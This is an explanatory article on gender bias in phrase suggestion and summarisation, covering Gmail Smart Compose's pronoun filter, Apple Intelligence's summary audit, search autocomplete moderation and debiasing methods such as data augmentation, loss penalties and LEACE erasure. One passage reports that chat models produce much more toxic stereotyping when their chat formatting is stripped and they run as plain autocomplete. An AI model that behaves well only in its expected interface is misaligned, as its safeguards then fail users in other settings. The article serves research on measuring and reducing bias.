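Lucy and colleagues provide a limited check of whether curated lists keep gendered words out of suggested replies. They placed more than 240 first names in messages such as "It's been a good week. Annie got promoted." and tested three systems. Google's ML Kit, a toolkit for app developers, and an email reply system both chose from curated replies, while DialoGPT, a model trained on dialogue, wrote its own without any filtering. Only one of the three produced gendered pronouns or other gendered words, as in "Congrats man!" Lucy and colleagues do not say which one, but it was probably DialoGPT, the only one without a curated list.

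When Agolo, a New York startup that summarised business documents, could not tell which name a pronoun referred to, it added text instead of removing it. Its technology included several sentences from the original document so that readers could work out the reference from context. Agolo's chief technology officer told Reuters that longer copy was better than missing details. This works for a summary of a finished document, but an unfinished email may contain no such context.

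### What Google says about the rule now

Google does not mention pronouns on its current help page for Smart Compose. It cautions about human biases and says that it is researching "unintended bias and mitigation strategies". The passage is almost identical to a statement that a Google spokesperson gave Mashable in November 2018, and both include the remark that the conversation about how to handle bias "is ongoing". Google has also used the passage on its help page for Smart Compose in Google Chat.

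Google's last known public statement of the pronoun rule is the paper that Chen and colleagues presented in August 2019. They wrote that Google had "removed" the suggestions, and they described the filter as a temporary measure while they looked for other methods. Google may have kept, narrowed or replaced the rule since then. Lucy and colleagues' results suggest that Google's ML Kit replies still avoided gendered pronouns around 2023, but those replies come from a list, so the results are little evidence of how Smart Compose behaves.

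A Gmail user can test whether the ban is still in force by typing the investor sentence. If Smart Compose suggests "him", Google has dropped or loosened the ban. If no pronoun appears, the ban may still be in force, or no completion may have been probable enough for the model to suggest. A sentence that makes the pronoun almost certain, such as "My mother called and I told", is a better test. If Smart Compose never suggests "her" in such sentences but readily completes other predictable phrases, a filter is the most likely explanation.

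## What the pronoun filter misses and what it blocks needlessly

The pronoun filter changes what the writer sees and leaves the model as it was. Whatever the model has learned about gender and occupations can still reach the writer through words that aren't on the list. The list also takes no account of context, so the filter withholds some pronouns that involve no guess at all. Four invented suggestions show both kinds of error:

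| Text so far | Suggestion | Does it guess someone's gender? | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am meeting an investor next week. Do you want to meet | him | Yes | Withheld |
| The company is sending a | salesman | Yes | Shown |
| The nurse who helped me was a lovely | woman | Yes | Shown |
| My mother called and I told | her | No | Withheld |

### Job titles, names and descriptions

A filter that blocks only pronouns misses gendered job titles. In November 2018, when Google was already withholding "him" and "her" in Gmail, keyboards from Google and Apple completed "police" to "policeman" and "sales" to "salesman", according to a Reuters report reprinted by Global News.

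Developers can add such titles to the list, but they have to pick them by hand, because a rule against words ending in "-man" would also block "human" and "German". They also have to decide whether to block "chairman", which is some people's official title. Even a complete list of titles would miss other gendered nouns. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022), a study of children's products in search engines, shows a shopping site completing "cars for" to "cars for boys", which suggests a stereotype without using a pronoun or an occupation.

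A pronoun filter also misses gender expressed through first names. A system that continues "Our new engineer is called" with "David" assigns a gender as surely as one that suggests "he". Smart Compose had little opportunity to do this because it learned from emails without personal names, but models trained on ordinary text do see names. When Chen, Zhan and colleagues asked models for stories about workers, first names alone revealed the gender of nearly all the characters, so a pronoun filter would not have removed the gender pattern in those stories.

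A name in the input can also influence the output. According to *ChatGPT's Name Bias and Apple's Findings on AI's Lack of Reasoning*, a blog post about two industry studies, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's answers can vary with cues such as the user's name, and that some of the differences reflect harmful stereotypes. A chatbot's long answers leave more room for such bias than a five-word phrase, but it can appear in either without "he" or "she".

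The filter also has no effect on how a suggestion describes someone whose gender the writer has already stated. A model might offer "sweet" after "She was very" but "knowledgeable" after "He was very". Neither suggestion contains a pronoun, so the filter allows both. Casula and colleagues found differences of this kind in the open models they tested, which mentioned women's appearance more often than men's. Blocking "sweet" would also remove many harmless suggestions, and the word is a problem only if the model uses it more readily for women, which a developer can't detect from any single suggestion.

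### Languages that mark gender on other words

In English, pronouns convey much of the information about a person's gender. Spanish and French also mark gender on many nouns, adjectives and participles, so a filter based on a translated pronoun list would still let through many gendered suggestions.

In the Spanish sentence "Llamé a tu dentista, pero estaba ocupado" ("I called your dentist, but he was busy"), only the adjective shows the dentist's gender. It would be "ocupada" for a woman. "Dentista" is the same for a man and a woman, and Spanish normally drops the subject pronoun, so no word corresponds to "he". A model that completes "pero estaba" with this adjective has to use one of the two forms, and a pronoun filter would pass either.

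French has the same difficulty with a common email phrase. "I'm sorry for the delay" is "Je suis désolé pour le retard" if a man writes it and "Je suis désolée pour le retard" if a woman does. Suggesting either form means guessing the writer's gender, but a pronoun filter would miss this because the only pronoun, "je", has no gender. Smart Compose's personal model might help, since a woman's past emails would contain "désolée", but it would not help predict the gender of a dentist she has never mentioned.

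Even the pronouns are harder to list in languages such as French and Spanish. The French word "la" can mean "her", but it also means "the", so a filter that blocked it would remove "la réunion" ("the meeting"). In Spanish, "Do you want to meet him?" can be "¿Quieres conocerlo?", with the pronoun attached to the end of the verb, where a search for whole words would miss it. A filter for these languages therefore needs to analyse the grammar and work out whether each gendered form refers to a person, since the Spanish word "ocupado" ("busy") can describe a dentist or a telephone.

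Models associate stereotypes with these word endings. GENDER.ED's *Gendered by Design* reports on a test of 24 language models with 71,000 sentences in 30 languages. In one pair, the Polish sentences "Odkurzyłem całą podłogę" and "Odkurzyłam całą podłogę" both mean "I vacuumed the whole floor", but a man would write the first and a woman the second. Across the languages, the models linked feminine forms most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and masculine forms with toughness, strength, leadership and professionalism. These biases were stronger in the larger models.

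Companies may also put less work into filtering languages other than English. Rogers (2023), in *Algorithmic probing*, re-ran search queries that had once produced offensive results and found that Google moderated its search suggestions more in English than in southern European and Balkan languages. This finding is about search rather than Gmail, but three of the four languages Google added to Smart Compose after English (Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) are southern European.

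### Apple's summaries of ambiguous messages

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on Apple's phones and computers, summarises notifications, messages and emails. *On-Device Foundational Biases*, an audit that the non-profit AI Forensics published on 12 February 2026, tested the model behind the summaries on more than 70,000 short scenarios. Each scenario mentioned two people with different professions and contained a pronoun that could refer to either.

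As The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains, a correct summary should keep the ambiguity. Apple's model resolved the pronoun to one profession in 77 percent of summaries, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as matching "she" with the nurse and "he" with the surgeon. Taken together, the two figures divide the summaries as follows:

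| Result | Share of all summaries |
|---|---|
| Pronoun resolved along stereotypical lines | 0.77 × 0.67 = 52% |
| Pronoun resolved in some other way | 0.77 × 0.33 = 25% |
| Ambiguity kept | 23% |

If the model had chosen between the two professions at random, about half of its choices would have matched the stereotype. Its lean towards stereotypes is therefore clear but moderate, and more often the fault is that it fills in something the message left open. Its choices also closely followed the actual shares of women in US professions. Smart Compose went from an occupation to a pronoun, while Apple's model goes from a pronoun to an occupation, but both rely on the same learned association.

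A pronoun filter could miss gender bias in text that contains no pronouns. Suppose a message reads "The surgeon rang the nurse because she was running late", and the summary is "Nurse running late". The summary reflects a stereotyped guess that "she" is the nurse.

Withholding text is also a weaker option for summaries than for suggestions. When Gmail suggests nothing, the writer still knows what to write and only has to type a few more characters, but the reader of a summary doesn't know what the message contains. If the summary leaves out who is late, it omits the main news, and if the system shows no summary, the reader has to open the message. Apple did withhold summaries once, after its feature produced false summaries of news stories. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases*, the company switched off summaries for news apps while it worked on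 the problem. A better summary of the invented message would be "Surgeon or nurse running late", which requires the model to recognise that the sentence has two readings.

The 77 percent comes from scenarios that AI Forensics wrote to be ambiguous and ran through a tool Apple provides for app developers, so it is not an estimate for real messages. AppleInsider considers this the audit's biggest weakness, since people may rarely write such ambiguous sentences, and when they do, the rest of the conversation often makes the meaning clear. But the feature runs on hundreds of millions of devices, so even a rare error could affect many readers.

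In summaries of 200 BBC headlines, Apple's model kept women's first names 80 percent of the time and men's 69 percent, more often leaving men with only a surname. The Decoder notes that research links being called by surname alone to higher perceived status. Blocking a list of words would not remove that difference. The auditors also compared models on 900 scenarios about other traits, such as disability and religion. Apple's model invented a link in 15 percent of them, while Google's Gemma3-1B, about a third of its size, did so in 6 percent. The choice of model can evidently make a large difference to how often this happens, though this comparison did not cover gender and occupation.

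### When the email already settles the pronoun

Many emails make the person's gender clear. The writer may be discussing a mother or a brother, or may have typed "she" about the same person a few words earlier. The filter still removes pronoun suggestions in these cases, although the risk of a wrong pronoun, which justifies withholding "him" after "investor", is close to zero.

German is an extreme case because the noun usually determines the pronoun. After "die Tierärztin" (the female vet), "sie" (she) is a safe prediction. A pronoun filter would block "sie" but allow the noun, even though the system guesses the person's gender when it suggests the noun.

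The filter could allow a pronoun that the writer has already used. This works if the email mentions one person, but with two, the model may suggest the wrong pronoun. Mewes and colleagues found that the vast majority of errors in such cases came from repeating the other person's pronoun. When a single sentence about somebody else came in between, this repetition accounted for about 86 percent of one German model's errors. A cautious developer could therefore allow the exception only when the text mentions one person and contains one gendered pronoun. This would recover some of the lost suggestions, but the program would need a reliable way to count the people in an email.

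Google says the filter removes fewer than 1 percent of suggestions, but that is an average over all users. The share may be larger for people who often write about others, such as a personal assistant, a social worker or someone arranging care for a parent. Losing suggestions also matters more to people who type with difficulty, such as those with a tremor or dyslexia, because, as Robertson and colleagues point out, suggestions save keystrokes and help users avoid spelling mistakes.

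Suppose a user selects letters one at a time with an eye tracker and needs two seconds for each. "Did you want to meet him?" has 25 characters, counting spaces and the question mark, so entering it without the suggestion takes 50 seconds. Google could instead cut the phrase off before the pronoun and offer "Did you want to meet". The user would still choose the pronoun, and entering the last five characters would take only ten seconds.

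### What other filters have removed

Studies show that other filters also miss text they should block and block text needlessly. These studies include figures that Google has not published for Smart Compose.

Search autocomplete, like phrase suggestion, offers continuations of what a user types. Leidinger and Rogers (2023), in *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?*, compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, using the opening "Why are … so" with the names of social groups from eight categories. They recorded which queries produced no suggestions and how negative the remaining suggestions were. Google and DuckDuckGo moderated heavily and Yahoo much less. Overall, the engines moderated suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and ethnic groups the most, and those about age and gender less. Suggestions in the lightly moderated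 categories included derogatory stereotypes. Slides from their talk *How moderated are LLMs compared to search engine autocompletions?* (2023) list "sensitive" and "controlling" as completions for women, and "shallow" and "self-absorbed" for men.

In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in November 2023 with 146 groups. Google returned no suggestions for any of the seven sexual-orientation groups and returned some for only about a third of the 30 ethnic groups. Among Google's suggestions that kept both the question's wording and the group, more than half were negative in every category with results except nationality, and the rates were highest for age and gender.

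Google's search filter thus blocked all suggestions about some groups, including any harmless questions, but let through insults about women and old people. An empty result doesn't prove that Google filtered a phrase, because too few people may have searched for it, but Liu and colleagues think deliberate suppression is the more likely explanation for Google's pattern. Rogers found that Google also did not filter stereotypes about gendered professions in search, although it withheld "him" after "investor" in Gmail.

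The clearest measurements of overblocking come from studies of word blocklists. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers had deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's autocompletions. This removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic and found that only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

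Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was in, and found that the blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were also especially likely to be removed. The researchers read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual.

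A pronoun filter should not produce disparities of this size, because "he" and "she" are common in every variety of English and the rule blocks both. The C4 case is more useful as a warning about reusing a list. The blocklist removed a few suggestions from a search box, but when it was used to filter training data, it removed whole pages and changed what models could learn. A pronoun list that is tolerable in Gmail would be unsuitable for filtering training data, since it would delete almost every text about an individual man or woman.

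Robertson and colleagues measured how people respond to the kind of reply a pronoun filter removes. They first interviewed 15 employees of a technology company about email suggestions, then wrote 132 pairs of emails and replies in seven problem categories. One email read "I'm not feeling great. I'm going to go to the doctor's office", and its gender-assuming reply was "Let me know what he says". The researchers varied the sender and whether a greeting was included, and collected 9,504 ratings from 259 judges.

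The judges gave gender-assuming replies fairly high ratings and were more willing to send them unchanged than replies that were impolite, confusing or emotionally out of place. These results suggest that the ban is stricter than most users require. But when judges could explain how they would improve a reply, more than 80 of the 1,885 explanations showed concern about an assumed gender, which a company relying only on ratings or clicks would have missed. One judge had changed "she" to "they" because the person's gender was unknown. The explanations were optional and came from 136 people, so they don't show how common the concern is among email users. Asking people to improve a reply may also make them more critical than they would be in a hurry.

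### Is the ban oversensitive, and does it hide a fault?

Critics can use the ratings to argue that Google overreacted, because most people tolerate a wrong pronoun in a suggestion, the writer can ignore it, and the filter blocks correct suggestions for everyone to spare a few people an annoyance. Defenders can reply that a wrong "him" can do far more harm than a correct one does good. If the writer misses the error and sends the email, some of that harm falls on the person described, who never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the feature.

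This reply justifies some caution, but not a rule that withholds "her" after "my mother", and it doesn't settle who should decide what to filter. For *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users. They broadly agreed that companies should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, and some would also remove stereotypes about identity. They also wanted to know how the filtering works and to have their own tools, such as word filters. Gmail could keep the ban as the default and offer a setting that allows gendered pronouns. This would suit a writer who relies on suggestions to save keystrokes, although the investor would still have no say.

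The other objection is that the filter hides the model's bias. Any user could otherwise discover it by typing a sentence about an investor, but the filter blocks the pronoun that would reveal it, so outsiders can't tell whether the model has improved. The company has less reason to fix a problem that no longer embarrasses it, and the biased suggestions could reappear in any product that uses the model without the filter.

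Leidinger and Rogers (2024), in *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, gave seven chat models the openings of questions about 171 social groups, such as "Why are older women", and checked whether the models refused or produced toxic text. With the normal chat formatting, most of the models produced few toxic answers. When the formatting was removed and the models worked as plain autocomplete, toxic stereotyping increased greatly across models. The parallel with Gmail is imperfect because the developers had trained these models to behave well, rather than only filtering their output. Still, the result shows that a model can behave well in one interface and produce stereotypes in another.

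Adding a safety instruction did not reliably help either. It raised Llama-2's refusal rate from 72 to 99 percent by one measure, but Sailor's toxic answers rose from 12 to 60 and Falcon's from 162 to 222.

Google can answer that the filter hides biased suggestions without hiding the bias itself. The public knows about the investor and nurse examples because Google's own staff disclosed them, and its engineers can still measure the problem by reading the model's probabilities directly. It is reasonable to protect users while the engineers look for a repair. But this defense depends on Google following up, and it has published no later measurement of Smart Compose's default pronouns, so outsiders cannot check whether the temporary measure led to a repair.

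### Showing both forms

Google chose a different remedy for its translation service. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation into English has to add a gender that the original lacks. In November 2018, Google Translate translated a gender-neutral Turkish phrase about a soldier as "he's a soldier", while Amazon's service used "she". AI experts quoted in the Global News reprint wanted companies to show several possible translations.

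Google announced such a change on 6 December 2018. Slator, a news site about the translation industry, reported that Google Translate had begun to give both a feminine and a masculine form for single words translated from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for gender-neutral phrases translated from Turkish into English. For whole phrases, the system first identified whether the source text was gender-neutral. It then produced a feminine and a masculine version, using a model trained on data with gender labels, and finally filtered out unsuitable results. Google put the system's reliability in producing both forms at 99 percent.

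The change covered only part of the problem. Eva Vanmassenhove, then a machine translation doctoral student at Dublin City University, told Slator that French and Spanish translations of "I am a nurse" would still be feminine and those of "I am a surgeon" masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was translated in the masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" in the feminine. These examples date from the service's launch, which Vanmassenhove regarded as a first stage, and Google may have extended or replaced the method since.

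In Smart Compose, this approach would mean showing "Did you want to meet him / her" and letting the writer choose, so the model's bias toward "him" would no longer determine which pronoun appears. Choosing might take longer than typing, a drawback shared by the pronoun menu that one of Lucy and colleagues' participants proposed. A pair also leaves out people who use "they", and one of the two pronouns must come first. Google's current help page for Smart Compose does not describe such a choice.

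### Suggesting "they"

The other alternative is to suggest "them" whenever the text doesn't indicate the person's gender. This needs no extra space on the screen, includes people who use "they", and doesn't require guessing a gender. However, some of Lucy and colleagues' participants found singular "they" ungrammatical, and it can also be ambiguous. After a sentence about an investor, the "them" in "Do you want to meet them?" might refer to one person or to a whole firm.

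Replacing a gendered pronoun with "they" can require changing the verb, as when "Let me know what he says" becomes "Let me know what they say". The correct form also depends on the pronoun's role in the sentence, so "her" becomes "them" in "I told her" but "their" in "I read her report". A language model can handle such changes if it generates the whole phrase with "they" from the start, whereas a program that substitutes words afterwards would need rules for each case.

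Some newer models already lean this way, but unevenly. If a developer left the decision to Llama-3.1-70B, for example, most of its male defaults would become neutral, but nurses and librarians would still be "she". Mewes and colleagues also cite English results in which models are worse at keeping to the pronoun a text has established for someone when it is "they" than when it is "he" or "she".

Gender-neutral pronouns are hardly an option in some other languages. German speakers have proposed new pronouns such as "xier" and "en", but they haven't agreed on which nouns go with which pronouns, and models rarely produce the new pronouns unprompted. In Spanish and French, a neutral pronoun alone would not be enough, because adjectives such as "ocupado" ("busy") and "désolé" ("sorry") are also gendered.

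Even in English, "they" works only when the person's gender is unspecified. A system that replaced every gendered pronoun would continue "My mother called and I told" with "them". To avoid this, the system has to determine whether the email already indicates which pronoun to use, a judgement that Google's blanket rule made unnecessary.

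## Changing the model instead of filtering its output

Google's developers regarded the pronoun filter as temporary. Chen and colleagues were still exploring algorithmic methods in 2019 but did not name them. Several such methods had already been published. Researchers use the term debiasing for changing a model's data, training, internal representations, weights or instructions to weaken an association it has learned.

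Changes to a phrase suggestion model should remove its tendency to suggest "him" rather than "her" after "investor", but keep its tendency to suggest "her" after "my mother", where the text determines the pronoun.

### Swapping genders in the training text

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, changed what the model learns from. Their method, counterfactual data augmentation, uses a list of word pairs such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress". A program replaces each listed word in the training text with its partner and adds the altered copy to the original. An invented example:

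| Original | Added copy |
|---|---|
| My mother is a nurse and she works nights. | My father is a nurse and he works nights. |

"Nurse" now occurs once with "she" and once with "he", so it no longer helps to predict the pronoun. "Mother" still goes with "she" and "father" with "he". The method therefore removes the link between occupations and pronouns but keeps the link between gendered nouns and pronouns, as phrase suggestions require.

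In the invented corpus of twenty messages, the ten about nurses contain "him" twice and "her" eight times. The swapped copies contain "him" eight times and "her" twice, so together there are ten of each. The best value for P(her | nurse) falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and P(him | investor) falls from 0.7 to 0.5 in the same way.

Lu and colleagues tested augmentation on a small recurrent network trained on Wikipedia text. They compared the log probabilities of occupations after openings such as "He is a" and "She is a". Augmentation cut the average difference by 85 percent, from 0.054 to 0.008. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose only from 83.39 to 83.63.

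However, the bias was small to begin with. A difference of 0.054 means that an occupation was about 5.5 percent more probable after one pronoun than after the other. The test also measures how pronouns affect the prediction of occupations, while Smart Compose predicted pronouns from occupations.

Mechanically swapping gendered words introduces errors in names and facts, such as changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that leaves a gendered word unchanged when it refers to a proper noun, but that version removed only 46 percent of the bias.

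Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that the exception for named people can even make the bias worse. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive, the gender-swapped copy keeps "he", so "he" appears with "executive" twice as often in the enlarged corpus. They therefore swapped the names too, using US social security records to pair 2,500 male first names with 2,500 female ones that were similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. They also tried altering each document with a probability of one half instead of adding a copy, which keeps the corpus at its original size.

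Swapping names made the most gendered words cluster less by gender, lowering a measure of cluster purity by 49 percent on average, but some associations remained. In vectors trained on news text with the substitution method, the association of male names with careers and female names with family fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 on a standard measure of effect size.

Swapping gendered words from a list also introduces errors. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) gives an example in which a dictionary changed Amy's "Bachelor of Science" into Frank's "Spinster of Science". The paper's alternative, a model that rewrites the whole sentence, kept that degree but changed a "Bachelor of Nursing" into a "Master of Nursing". Sentences that mention biological facts are harder still, since changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about a pregnant nurse produces an odd result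 with either method.

Names would have been less of a problem for Smart Compose, because Google had already replaced them with special tokens. The substitution method would also have avoided the need for a second copy of eight billion messages. But nobody on the project could look at the emails, so they couldn't have checked the altered messages for errors such as "bachelor of science" becoming "spinster of science".

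### Penalising the gap between "he" and "she"

A developer can leave the text alone and change the training objective. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, added a penalty for giving the two words of a gendered pair different probabilities. At each position in the text, the training program minimises:

loss = −log P(actual word) + λ × (1/G) × Σᵢ |log P(fᵢ) − log P(mᵢ)|

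Here fᵢ and mᵢ are the female and male words of a pair, G is the number of pairs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The invented corpus shows what the penalty does. With "him" and "her" as the only pair, and p standing for P(her | nurse), the average loss over the nurse messages is:

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p) + λ × |log p − log(1 − p)|

As long as p is above 0.5, setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.8 − λ. The penalty thus lowers the preferred pronoun's probability by λ until the two pronouns are level. It has the same effect where the pronoun is not in doubt. Suppose that "her" follows "My mother called and I told" in 99 percent of cases:

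| Penalty λ | P(her), nurse | P(him), investor | P(her), my mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A penalty just strong enough to make the gendered pronouns equally likely for a nurse also makes the model much less likely to use "her" for a mother. The values of λ in this example don't apply to the experiment, where Qian and colleagues averaged the penalty over a long list of pairs and applied it at every word. But the penalty has the same weakness there, and they suggested that future work develop a version that could distinguish biased mentions of gendered words from unbiased ones. They also noted that methods based on word pairs miss gendered words without a partner, such as "pregnant".

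The researchers trained recurrent networks on about eight million tokens of Daily Mail articles and measured bias in two ways. In a template test, they compared female and male words after openings such as "The doctor is a". In the other test, they had each model write 10,000 documents and measured how unevenly neutral words appeared near female and male ones.

| Training | Bias in templates | Bias in generated text | Male words per female word | Perplexity |
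|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.447 | 0.531 | 1.42 | 117.8 |
| Penalty on word vectors | 1.861 | 0.381 | 1.03 | 114.4 |
| Augmented text | 0.703 | 0.208 | 1.04 | 118.0 |
| Pronoun penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.492 | 1.45 | 118.6 |
| Pronoun penalty, λ = 1 | 0.000 | 0.218 | 1.05 | 121.0 |
| Pronoun penalty, λ = 0.5, and augmented text | 0.000 | 0.205 | 1.01 | 118.0 |

The ordinary model's template score of 1.447 means, by the paper's formula, that one word of a pair was typically about four times as probable as the other. Qian and colleagues emphasise that their penalty eliminated this difference, while augmentation only halved it.

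The row for λ = 0.01 shows that template tests can greatly overstate how much bias has been removed from a model. This weak penalty removed 92 percent of the bias in the templates but only 7 percent of the bias in the text the model wrote, which still contained far more male words than female ones.

*Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models* (Bordia and Bowman, 2019) introduced the penalty on word vectors, which discourages a gender component in the vectors of neutral words. Bordia and Bowman found that the penalty reduced bias up to a certain strength, beyond which perplexity rose and the model became unstable. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, it made the template score worse.

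Perplexity barely changes in most of these experiments, but it is a poor guide to whether pronoun predictions have become worse. In the invented corpus, replacing the learned probabilities with even odds lowers the log probability of each pronoun by an average of 0.14. If one word in fifty is such a pronoun, perplexity rises by about 0.3 percent. Lowering P(her) after "my mother" from 0.99 to 0.69 reduces its log probability by 0.36, but if this happens once in 500 words, perplexity rises by less than 0.1 percent. To find these losses, a developer has to test sentences in which the correct pronoun is known.

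### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

The best-known method is older than both of these and works on word vectors after training. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word vectors trained on Google News, with 300 numbers per word. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. A single direction, which they called the gender direction, g, accounted for most of the variation in these differences.

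For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", the method removes the component along g and rescales the result to length one:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along the gender direction g. Every neutral word is then equally close to both members of each pair. The developer must decide which words are neutral, because "nurse" should lose its gender component and "mother" should keep it.

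According to Hall Maudslay and colleagues, the method led to 68 percent fewer analogies that human judges considered stereotyped. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that it can also remove useful distinctions. "Grandfather" has a meaning that "grandmother" lacks, as in "to grandfather a regulation," and a language model that treats the two words alike loses that difference.

The method did much worse inside a working language model. When Lu and colleagues applied it to their trained network, the bias fell by 72 percent, but perplexity rose from 83 to 1,128 because the later layers had learned to work with the original vectors. That makes the model useless for suggesting phrases. Correcting the vectors before training avoids this problem, but in a related system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, Lu and colleagues concluded that the network had relearned the bias by the end of training.

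### What Gonen and Goldberg could still recover

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that projection mostly hides the bias. An example with three invented numbers per word shows why. The first number is the gender component, and the other two represent contexts of care and of machinery:

| Word | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
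| Engineer | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1) |

After projection, neither word is closer to "she" than to "he". But if most of the words that leaned female also occur in contexts of care, they can still be identified by the second number. In real vectors, "nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most female-leaning and 500 most male-leaning words in the original vectors, excluding words gendered by definition. A program given no information about gender sorted the corrected vectors into two clusters, which matched the original division with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words, and it predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent before. A second debiasing method, which separates gender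 information during training, did only slightly better on the clustering test and worse on the classifier test.

Even after the direct link between word vectors and the pronouns is removed, a language model can still learn which words tend to precede "him" or "her". It does not choose pronouns by the distances between word vectors. It passes the vectors through further layers, which can learn, for example, that words about care tend to precede "her". Gonen and Goldberg considered the direct link less worrying than associations between implicitly gendered words, which might lead a program that screens job applications to favour men.

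### Erasing gender more thoroughly

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the single chosen direction with a search. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction w that it used from every vector x, so that x′ = x − (w · x)w, where w has length one.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than chance.

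After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100 to 49.3 percent. The clusters no longer matched gender, and the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used also did no better than chance, which answers much of their criticism. But a small neural network still recovered gender with 85 percent accuracy, and occupations largely kept their old neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and the share of its neighbours with the same lean fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

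Removing dozens of directions can damage other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds and disturbs the remaining vectors less. *LEACE* (2023) then gave an exact solution. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average vector. The smallest change that achieves this is:

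r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the direction in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, the formula removes at most one direction.

The researchers tested erasure on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. They measured how much the classifier's success rate differed between women and men in the same profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction.

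The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the researchers suspect that no general method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses the nonlinear case by replacing the linear classifier with a neural network and projecting along the network's gradients.

A more basic limit remains even for linear methods. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that when a sensitive attribute is associated with the thing a system is supposed to predict, no linear erasure can do everything one might want. In terms of nurses and gender, the covariance between the vectors x and gender z has two parts:

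Cov(x, z) = average covariance within occupations + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of nurses in the data, m₁ and m₀ are the average vectors of nurses and of everyone else, and ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of women in the two groups. If an erasure method makes both the total and the covariance within occupations zero, the last term must also be zero. Since the shares of women differ, m₁ must then equal m₀, and a linear classifier can no longer distinguish nurses from other people.

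He and colleagues tested this on image data, including chest X-rays, where standard erasure left the sensitive attribute detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. They proposed a version of LEACE that removes gender-like information only within each group. This would not fix the investor sentence, because the email contains no information about the investor's gender beyond the occupation, so there is nothing within the group to remove. The bias lies entirely in the step from occupation to pronoun, which their version deliberately leaves in place.

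Could a developer instead erase gender at the last moment, just before the model chooses a word? Most language models compute each word's raw score as z_w = u_w · h + b_w, where h is the hidden state, u_w is a vector for the word and b_w is a constant. The log-odds score is therefore:

s = (u_he − u_she) · h + (b_he − b_she)

Removing the component of h along u_he − u_she makes s the same after every text. The investor and the nurse would get identical odds of "he" versus "she", and no nonlinear information left in h could change that. But "my mother" and "my brother" would also get those odds, because the projection removes the pronoun preference even where the text establishes gender.

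Erasing a concept throughout a network can also worsen its text predictions. When the LEACE researchers removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Gender matters less to grammar than parts of speech do, so erasing it should do less harm. The researchers called for experiments on narrower concepts.

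### Editing the parts that carry the association

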